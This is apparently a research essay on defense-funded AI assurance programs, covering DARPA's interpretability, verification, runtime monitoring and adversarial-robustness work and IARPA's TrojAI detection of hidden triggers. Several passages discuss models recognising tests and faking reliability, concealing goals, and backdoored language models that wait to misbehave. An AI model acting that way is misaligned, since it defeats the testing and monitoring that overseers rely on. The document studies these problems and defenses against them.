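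In defense, the change in vocabulary could mislead the officials responsible for managing risk, who may assume that a "safety case" meets the usual standard. The new meanings have also made safety easier to dismiss. In a February 2025 speech, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They add that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so a lower threshold for a targeting system could eventually affect civilian infrastructure.

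Pentagon policy has since moved in the direction they feared. The Department of War strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute. It also sets a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for anything like the truck's 30,000 approaches. The Navy's AI strategy also accepts imperfect alignment in order to move faster, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

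This is good evidence that the Pentagon is accepting more risk, but not that the vocabulary of AI safety is the cause. The strategy's stated reason is a race for military dominance, and a department in a hurry can waive its tests without using that vocabulary. The most disturbing example that Khlaaf and Myers West give has the same weakness. The Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although the models' poor accuracy in Arabic was already on record. The example doesn't show that talk of alignment persuaded the military to rely on them.

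Alignment researchers can also reply that the truck's 30,000 approaches would show little if its model could tell when it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could. Traditional hazard analysis also traces how a fault in one part leads to a failure of the whole, but in a model that has learned the wrong goal, every part may work exactly as built. Such a model could feign reliability during testing, meeting the threshold on paper but exceeding it in use. Alignment researchers would keep the threshold and look for evidence that a model cannot fake.

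Khlaaf and Myers West consider claims about what a model intends to be speculative and impossible to verify. Some of the best evidence that models recognize tests appeared after they wrote. But their position doesn't depend on whether they are right about intent, because they think established safety engineering would already rule out many AI systems for military use. By that standard, the military shouldn't use a model unless someone can show that it meets the safety threshold. If a model faked its test results, that would only strengthen their case for excluding it.

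Both sides therefore distrust a model that has only passed its benchmarks, but they disagree about whether to fund research that might one day justify using it. An alignment team could do that research within the older discipline. The team would have to name a specific use, accept a threshold set by someone else, and present its evidence about hidden goals as one part of a safety case. Showing that the model meets the threshold would be hard, because there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that a model is concealing a goal.

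### Willingness to take defense money

A host needs researchers who will work for it, and the best-known survey on the question is now old. It was conducted in spring 2020, two years after employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies and received 160 responses. The paper's title, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), quotes two respondents' reasons for and against working on Pentagon AI projects. Of those surveyed, 38% felt positive about such work, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

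In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five hypothetical contracts. Of the 21 people offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of the 19 offered a project to assist American combat efforts. These groups were tiny, and the 42% represents only eight people. The combat project was also fairly mild, since it involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers rather than autonomous weapons.

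Most respondents said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research. The "basic research" label evidently matters to researchers, whether or not Widder and colleagues are right that it shouldn't. The drawback respondents cited most often was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. Those who felt positive about defense projects worried more about limited resources and security clearances. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI that February, but two-thirds of respondents knew nothing about them, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness.

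Aiken and colleagues, whose survey had a 4% response rate, call their results a first step and not definitive. They surveyed company employees, not the academics who would apply for most basic-research grants. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much larger survey that reached more academics. It analyzed 4,260 responses from summer 2024, 77% of them from people at universities or research organizations. Asked how government funding for AI should change, respondents clearly favored healthcare and education and showed "much weaker enthusiasm for military AI." Two-thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, which leaves them less room to disclaim responsibility for military uses of their work. But a researcher can want the government to spend less on military AI and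 still accept a grant. The response rate was also low, at 7.6%.

The most recent evidence comes from protests by Google employees, who urged their chief executive in April 2026 to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." Nearly 600 people signed at first, and a Google DeepMind researcher later put the total at around a thousand. Google made the deal anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists had made it harder for staff to organize. The following week, DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign to form a union (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026).

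These employees were protesting against putting finished models on classified networks with few enforceable limits. A grant for publishable research on how models learn goals is very different, and some of them might well accept one. Neither the surveys nor the protests show how many alignment researchers would. If the share who refuse is close to the quarter in the CSET survey, a defense program could still fill its places, but it would draw on the people most comfortable with military work, who might ask different research questions from those who stayed away.

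### Facts in dispute

People who think it wrong to work for any military will not change their minds because a program turns out to be open and well run. For others, much depends on facts that the record of past programs can help establish. Supporters expect the work that militaries fund to overlap heavily with alignment research and researchers to publish freely. Critics expect mostly reliability testing and help with weapons, with classification and contract terms restricting publication. They also disagree about whether a researcher on a defense grant can pursue a question that the agency never asked, or whether the military purposes in the calls for proposals end up determining the work. How long the support lasts also matters, because the moral compromise is harder to justify for three years of funding than for twenty.

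## What DARPA's Explainable AI program paid for and found

DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI), which ran from 2017 to 2021, offers early evidence on whether assurance funding produces research that alignment can use. DARPA wanted systems whose decisions analysts and soldiers could understand. Some of the researchers it funded studied the internals of neural networks in much more detail than a soldier would need, and their work contributed to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

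### Explanations for analysts and operators

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) set out the plan for potential bidders, who could work on either or both of two problems. In the first, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from a system that classifies events in a mass of video, images and text, and has to decide which are false alarms. In the second, an operator sends a simulated drone on missions. The drone has learned a decision policy, a rule for choosing actions, by reinforcement learning. After each mission, the operator reviews the drone's explanations and decides which future missions to give it.

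DARPA chose eleven teams. Five worked on the analyst's problem, three on the operator's and three on both, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Each team had to build an explainable model and an interface to explain it. Gunning had expected to spend between $800,000 and $2 million a year on each team, so eleven teams would have cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year.

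Many of the teams' test problems had little to do with war, such as the computer game StarCraft II, Atari games, cooking videos, and questions about photographs. Gunning had asked for problems general enough to suit many approaches and perhaps an open international competition. The teams could publish work on these problems without revealing anything about military data.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The team reviewed the literature in psychology and the philosophy of science, and collected cases of people explaining complex systems to one another. In the team's account, a good explanation improves users' mental model, their idea of how the system behaves, which should then help them do the task and judge when to trust the system.

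The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, used this account to plan experiments. Some users would get full explanations, some partial ones and some none, while a control group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. The experimenters would ask users how satisfied they were and measure how well they did the task, whether they relied on the system at the right times, and whether they could predict what it would do in new situations. An alignment researcher would care most about whether users could predict the system's behavior, because someone who understood the truck could say where it would go when its lead vehicle turned off the route.

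### The assumed cost in accuracy

Gunning justified the program with a chart that compared machine-learning methods by accuracy and explainability. It showed deep learning as the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, as the least accurate and easiest to explain. The chart was "notional," meaning it illustrated an idea and was not based on measurements. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

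The teams tried three approaches. Some altered deep networks so that they learned features people could recognize, or trained a second network to produce explanations. Others started with models whose structure people could read and tried to make them more accurate. Still others treated a finished model as a black box, experimented on it, and fit a simpler model to its behavior. The simpler model can match the original's behavior in every recorded case and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, "drive to the depot" could match every recorded trip of a truck that had actually learned to follow its lead vehicle.

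Some of the program's results suggest that the trade-off between performance and explainability is less general than the chart implied. Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a technique from Berkeley called Guided Zoom. It compares the part of an image that led to a classification with the evidence the model relied on in training, and it can correct the classification if the two don't match. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. These are modest gains on a narrow kind of task, but they came from a method first developed for explanation. In May 2022, however, the U.S. Department of Defense was still promising developers "design options that cover the performance-versus-explainability trade space" on its *XAI* (2022) project page.

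### When explanations helped users

By Turek's count, 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. About 85% did an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900, in person or by video call.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that did not. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them took effort, which could make users perform worse. Users' trust rose further when they could also give the system advice, such as written rules for a self-driving car.

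The finding about wrong answers is the most encouraging one for assurance, because catching errors is the main reason to want an explanation. But Turek presented it as a general lesson, without saying how large the effect was. The findings on preference and trust are harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable, and a fluent explanation could also persuade people to trust an unreliable one.

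Two smaller projects came closer to what alignment researchers want. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists examples chosen to teach them how it decided. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm itself. Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool for examining classifiers that someone had secretly tampered with during training. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone.

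One of the teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* that explanations had to be closely tailored to each scenario, which makes it harder to build one explanation tool for many military uses. The team also found that many reinforcement-learning agents that seemed to perform well were "extremely brittle." This second finding may be more useful for alignment, since high scores had made the agents look more capable than they were.

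### Helpful explanations and true ones

Gunning and Aha wrote that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that the real measure was how much an explanation helped its user. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) expresses the same idea, describing explanations as always "for someone, about something." This standard is sensible for a tool that analysts have to use, but an alignment researcher also needs the explanation to be true, even if nobody finds it helpful.

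An explanation can satisfy users and help them predict a system's behavior even when it misstates the cause of that behavior. Suppose the truck reports that it stopped because it saw a stop sign, when it actually stopped because the vehicle in front did. The operator might find the report clear and satisfying, and could use it to predict the truck's behavior correctly at every junction where the lead vehicle stopped at the sign. A user study would expose the error only if it included a junction where the lead vehicle didn't stop.

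Saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to show which parts most affected a model's output, have this problem. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. For instance, a researcher might see a bright patch over an enemy ship and say that the agent is avoiding the ship, but the map only shows that those pixels matter. Atrey and colleagues turned such explanations into hypotheses about what the agent would do if the game were different, and tested them on Atari games with three kinds of map. They concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them. Jensen was an investigator on one of the XAI teams, so this criticism came partly from inside the program.

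### How researchers label a network's units

A second method begins inside the network, with its units. In an image network, a unit is a small component that scans the image and becomes active wherever it detects a certain pattern. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, devised an automatic way to find out which patterns match concepts that people have words for. It works in three steps:

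1. Collect images in which people have marked the regions that show each concept, such as "dog," "wheel" or "red."
2. Run the images through the trained network and record where each unit is active. Keep only the strongest activity, the top 0.5% for that unit across all the images.
3. Measure how well each unit's active regions match the marked regions for each concept, and label the unit with the best match.

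The measure of the match is called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where unit $k$ is strongly active, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that people marked as concept $c$. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, the regions marked as wheels cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The combined area is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. They also asked people whether the labels described what the units responded to. In the last of the five layers tested, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

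One of their experiments bears on the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy. They mixed the signals from a layer's 256 units into 256 new combinations. A later layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the network can still give the same answers, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A network's units can therefore become much less readable while its accuracy stays the same. More accurate networks were not generally less readable either, since deeper architectures tended to have more units that matched concepts.

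The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), points out that the method cannot find a concept missing from the labeled images, such as "the corner of a room." The method also misses concepts that several units represent together. For either reason, it could miss a learned goal that nobody anticipated.

A label also doesn't show that the unit caused a decision. A unit might respond to wheels without affecting whether the network answers "bicycle." The journal version partly addresses this by examining the final step of a classification, where a simple classifier multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The largest products show which units contributed most to the answer. In one case the classifier misclassified gardening as cutting vegetables, and one of the main contributing units had misidentified the ground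 as a table. That is a clue about the classifier's error, but it doesn't explain why the unit misidentified the ground.

### Switching units off and restoring them

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether units in image-generating networks cause particular objects to appear. They used the labeling method to find units whose activity matched objects such as trees, then forced sets of those units off to see whether the objects disappeared, and on to see whether they appeared. In a network that drew conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 they chose. Switching off the units for tables and chairs only made those objects smaller. Switching on the units for doors added doors to buildings but not to the sky, so later parts of the network could override those units.

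The researchers also found 20 units that produced visible flaws. Switching them off improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a label because it shows that these particular units affected realism.

Four years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the same idea to a language model's knowledge of facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown," which the model should complete with "Seattle":

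- In the first run, they record the model's internal activity as it gives the right answer.
- In the second, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle," which usually makes the right answer less likely.
- In the third, they keep the noise but restore one piece of internal activity from the first run.

If restoring that piece makes "Seattle" much more likely again, the piece must carry information that the model uses. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer's activity at the last part of the subject's name recovered as much as 8.7 points.

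The researchers then used a technique they called ROME to alter the weights in one such layer and give the model a false fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. In 7,500 tests, the edit made the false answer more likely than the true one almost every time, and for 96% of rephrased questions. Facts about similar subjects were mostly unharmed, with the model favoring the right answer for 75% of them, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the false fact reduced the share of right answers about similar subjects to 40%.

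These experiments show much more about causes than a saliency map does, but they don't show that the original fact was stored only where the researchers edited the model. A change in one place could override information held elsewhere. Meng and colleagues also studied simple facts, one at a time. They had not tested other kinds of learned belief, such as logical or spatial knowledge, and finding out what goal a system has learned would be harder still.

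### Who paid for the interpretability work

DARPA did not start this line of research. *Network Dissection* came out in April 2017, a month before the program began, and its acknowledgments do not mention DARPA. The later papers do:

| Paper | First posted | Defense funding named | Other funding named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | April 2017 | Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | National Science Foundation, companies |
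| *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations* | November 2017 | DARPA XAI, Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | National Science Foundation, companies |
| *GAN Dissection* | November 2018 | DARPA XAI | National Science Foundation, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations* | February 2022 | DARPA XAI, DARPA SAIL-ON | Open Philanthropy alignment grant, Israel Science Foundation |

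Network Dissection already existed when DARPA took it up, but the Pentagon had supported it from the beginning through the same basic-research fellowship that Widder and colleagues criticize for its military aims. Gunning's November 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the method as the contribution of MIT, which belonged to a team led by William Ferguson of the defense contractor Raytheon BBN. The team planned to use labeled units to produce sentences for users, such as an explanation that an object is a bicycle because it has wheels and handlebars.

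Editing facts in a language model differed greatly from that plan, and from the program's problems of sorting multimedia data and flying simulated drones. Yet Meng and colleagues acknowledge XAI funding, and they thank a Bill Ferguson, apparently the same man, for discussions, financial support and encouragement. This is some evidence that researchers on a DARPA contract could pursue questions DARPA had not asked, which is one of the conditions for shelter. An alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also supported the paper.

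Other researchers have continued to use these methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model with a different design. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes both stages of GAN Dissection, although a description in a survey is weaker evidence of influence than direct use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) presents a framework for checking explanations of single units, including the components found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate a layer's activity into more readable parts. Network Dissection addressed the same problem, but that doesn't prove the new framework descends from it.

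Acknowledgments don't show how much DARPA's money mattered. They show that a grant supported some of the authors, but not which experiments it paid for or whose idea the work was. Researchers often list every grant they hold. The MIT group already had other funders and a working method, and might have written the same papers without DARPA, perhaps more slowly. Comparing the group with similar ones that DARPA turned down for the program would provide better evidence.

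## Assured Autonomy and the programs on robustness and hidden triggers

Researchers on Assured Autonomy, another DARPA program, tried to guarantee how learned systems would behave, while the XAI teams worked on explaining such systems to their users. The program covered vehicles with learned components, such as a neural network that locates the road in camera images to guide the steering. Existing safety standards did not fit these vehicles. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the standards were mostly for systems with a person in control, and the methods then in use assumed that a system stops learning once it enters service.

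DARPA's alternative was "continual assurance," which treats the evidence gathered before deployment as provisional. It has three parts:

- Before deployment, engineers prove or test that the learned component behaves safely under stated conditions.
- During operation, monitors watch for danger and for conditions that the earlier evidence did not cover.
- An assurance case, of which a safety case is one kind, ties the evidence to a claim about the system, and engineers update it as conditions change.

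An assurance case for the army truck might support the claim that the truck will stop at every stop sign on a particular base. A proof could cover the braking software, and a monitor could detect fog. If all the road trials took place in summer, the first snowfall would be a reason to revise the case.

### What a proof about a network must cover

Proving that a network is safe means showing that

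$$\text{for every } x \in X, \quad f(x) \in Y$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs it might receive and $Y$ is the set of safe outputs. A single bad input disproves the claim. Testing cannot prove it unless the tests cover all of $X$, which usually contains far too many inputs to try.

One way to cover all of $X$ at once is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, a method called interval bounds. Suppose a tiny network has one input, $x$, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero:

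$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The output $y$ is safe if it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval method puts $y$ between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. Yet the network is safe, because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the method tracks each neuron separately and so includes the case where both equal 1. That case is impossible, since $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x$ is 1, and $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $x$ is −1.

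The error grows with depth. If a second pair of neurons does the same thing to $2y - 1$, the true output still lies between 0 and 1, but the method starts from a range of −1 to 3 and arrives at an upper bound of 4. Each further pair doubles the bound, so after ten pairs it is 1,024, while the true maximum is still 1.

Cutting the input range into pieces fixes this. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is always zero and the bound on $y$ is exactly 1. The bound is the same on the other half, so two easy proofs cover the whole range. But the ten-pair network needs 1,024 pieces to get exact bounds, and it has only one input. An aircraft-taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes color images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 inputs, and has more than two million parameters. Better verification tools track how neurons depend on one another and split the range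 only where that helps, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially.

These tools already find faults in small networks. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of the contractor Collins Aerospace describes a check of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The check confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. The network takes positions, headings and speeds as inputs, not images, and Cofer thought vision networks could not yet meet the standards for the most safety-critical uses.

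Vision systems are hard to verify partly because they are large, but also because no formula defines the set of all images a camera might take of a runway. An engineer can define $X$ as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, but if that photograph was taken at noon, a proof about $X$ does not cover images taken in late afternoon.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, became one of the program's main test cases. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and at what angle, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

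*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes a Berkeley team's search for failures in TaxiNet. Boeing gave the team a version of the system without revealing which images it had been trained on, so the team did not know in advance where the gaps might be. The team ran more than 4,000 simulated 30-second trips, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Because some trips began as much as 8 meters off the centerline, the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 meters of it, and passed if it then stayed within that distance. It passed in 55.2% of the trips and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

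The network did badly in dim early-morning light and where a crossing runway hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon. When they repeated the trips with the simulator's shadows switched off, the erratic behavior disappeared. This was a causal test, like switching off units in GAN Dissection, except that the researchers changed the scene rather than the network. They also gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. The controller then passed every time in the conditions where it had failed, so the fault lay in the network.

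The team retrained TaxiNet on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions:

| Version of TaxiNet | Trips that passed | Trips that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

Even the best of these versions handled the runway crossing poorly. The trips included difficult starts, so the figures don't estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in service. They do show how far it was from the strictest of the four levels Khlaaf and Myers West describe, which allows one failure in 10,000.

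Despite the word "formal" in its title, this work searched for failures and did not prove safety. The formal part was the requirement, which the team wrote in a logic that software could check automatically. Other researchers came closer to proof by replacing the network with something simpler. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts the network's estimates into a small number of positions and models the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of moving from one state to another are fixed. This model lets researchers calculate the chance of a failure, but the result holds only while the network misjudges positions as often as the model assumes, and afternoon shadows would change that rate.

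### Monitors around an unproven network

Since nobody could prove the camera network safe, Collins Aerospace built safeguards around it. The classic design for such safeguards is the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced but unverified controller runs the vehicle until a check detects danger and a simpler backup takes over. Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that advance proof, even when both controllers are neural networks.

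The unverified controller can also be a human. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that takes over from a pilot to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. Here the pilot is the part that nobody can verify. The paper calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

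The Collins system for taxiing had no backup for steering, so its only safety responses were to slow or stop the aircraft. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimated the distance from the centerline without using the neural network. One used GPS, another used conventional software that looks for the painted line, and the third used motion sensors. A selector chose whichever estimate was most reliable at the time, and a separate program ordered the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

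The team generated the selector and the speed program from formal specifications, with proofs that both were correct. These simple parts guarded the network, which was too complicated to prove correct. To test the arrangement, the team ran a deliberately bad network, trained only on morning images, at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The test showed that the safeguard could catch one kind of failure, but not how often it would miss others.

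DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) also describes tests of the researchers' tools on real vehicles. A small test aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it, and it stopped when something obscured the camera. HRL Laboratories tested its tools on an off-road military vehicle that had to follow a planned path around obstacles. An undersea vehicle inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map. Program manager Sandeep Neema said that important work remained before any of this would be eligible for real-world use. Collins later demonstrated a system closer to classic Simplex. Its software compared a neural network's plan for avoiding another aircraft with a backup planner's and chose between them.

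Cofer's team also built an assurance case for taxiing, arguing that the aircraft was safe because the monitors were diverse, the proofs covered the selector and the speed program, and the rules for slowing and stopping were sound. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the same example to study how such an argument could change over time. It traces a departure from the runway back to causes such as a steering malfunction or hidden centerline markings. If an airfield's markings turned out to fade faster than expected, engineers could revise that part of the argument without starting again.

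The program produced public tools and test cases that researchers have used outside it. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still used the taxiing problem, with a simulated robot in place of the aircraft. This openness is one of the program's more useful features for alignment researchers.

### Defenses against deliberate manipulation

Assured Autonomy dealt mainly with natural hazards such as shadows and poor light. Another DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with adversarial robustness. When the program began, according to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks required less and less knowledge of the target and increasingly defeated the defenses against them. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team under what Intel called a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" award.

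GARD's public products included Armory, a testbed where researchers could try their defenses against known attacks and change the scenario to see whether the results still held. Armory used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the program and GARD researchers developed further, according to DARPA (2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that by March 2024, DARPA had passed defensive tools from the program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

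A testbed can show that a defense fails, but it cannot provide the guarantee in the program's name, because a defense that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. DARPA has since returned to the subject with the robustness challenges in AI Forge.

### TrojAI's search for hidden triggers

IARPA's TrojAI program, which started in 2020, studied models that someone had sabotaged before delivery with a hidden trigger, such as a sticker in an image or a phrase in a question. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, came out in January 2026.

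The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers trained batches of models, some clean and some with hidden triggers. Research teams then submitted software that had to tell the two kinds apart without being given the triggers. Outsiders could also enter through a public leaderboard. The rounds moved from image classifiers to game-playing agents, malware detectors and, by 2024, language models.

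Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior. It took much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

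The detectors' perfect scores on language models in the April 2024 round may have depended on how the testers made the models. The standard measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen sabotaged model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The four leading teams had detectors that scored 1.0 in that round, where the sabotaged models had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors for an earlier question-answering round held up better, with a median loss of less than 0.05.

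In a separate experiment, researchers looked inside 40 sabotaged language models. They used a linear probe, a simple test on a model's internal activity. They ran each model on inputs that set off the hidden behavior and on inputs that did not, and averaged the activity for each group. The probe then scored a new input as

$$s(h) = (\mu_{\text{active}} - \mu_{\text{normal}}) \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the model's activity on that input, and $\mu_{\text{active}}$ and $\mu_{\text{normal}}$ are the two averages. A high score means that the activity resembles the cases where the hidden behavior occurred. To make sure that the probe was not just recognizing the trigger's last word, the researchers also put that word alone into some of the normal inputs.

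The best probe for each trigger had a median score of 0.993, and most of the signal appeared by the fourth of the models' 32 layers. The average score was 0.998 when the sabotage trained a model to misbehave immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the misbehavior could come at any later point. A model that waits for a good moment to misbehave would be more like the second, harder case.

Other attempts at interpretation were less successful. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one clean and one sabotaged model to see whether the trigger activated distinct features. The activated features differed between the models, but they also differed on harmless inputs, so the experiment was inconclusive.

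Some clean models had learned shortcuts that worked like planted triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans." They often set off false alarms, which was a nuisance for a program looking for sabotage. For alignment researchers they may be the more interesting finding, since the army truck also learned to follow its lead vehicle through a shortcut.

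Even a correct detection does not make a model safe to use, because repair methods could weaken a trigger but no one could be certain that they had removed it. The report also calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. The perfect scores in 2024 do not contradict this, because the triggers in that round were fixed strings of words, whereas a real trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The program also did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters.

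### Guarantees for newer systems: AIQ and CLARA

Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) applies the idea of a guarantee to generative AI. DARPA wants mathematics that can use some test results to predict how a model will do on tests it has not taken. DARPA's *AIQ* notes that today's evaluations resemble quizzes for people, although a model may answer differently when a question is reworded. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), set a target of predictions within 5% of the actual test value. It planned two 18-month phases, with January 2025 as the start date for budgeting, and called for evaluation on open models such as Llama. DARPA encouraged teams to release their software openly.

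Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the contractor received $3.7 million to test the theories that other teams produce. The early output it describes is a workshop paper on how to document evaluations, which is useful groundwork but does not show whether the mathematics works.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calculates upper limits on the error rates of language models that act as judges, and its results illustrate how hard such guarantees are to obtain. With a common fine-tuning method, a model with eight billion parameters made errors in 11.2% of test cases, but the guaranteed limit was 100%, which is uninformative. A different method lowered the limit to 17.8% but raised the test error rate to 15.1%. Limits of this type also assume that new cases come from the same source as the old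 ones, and an enemy would try to violate that assumption.

CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, is meant to build logical reasoning and language models together, so that a system can prove its answers from rules that people can read and edit. In *CLARA*, DARPA criticizes the industry's habit of tacking logical reasoning onto a language model as a safeguard. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability." Teams must make their systems fully verifiable with no more errors than the best existing ones, so DARPA does not accept the trade-off between accuracy and explainability that Gunning assumed for XAI.

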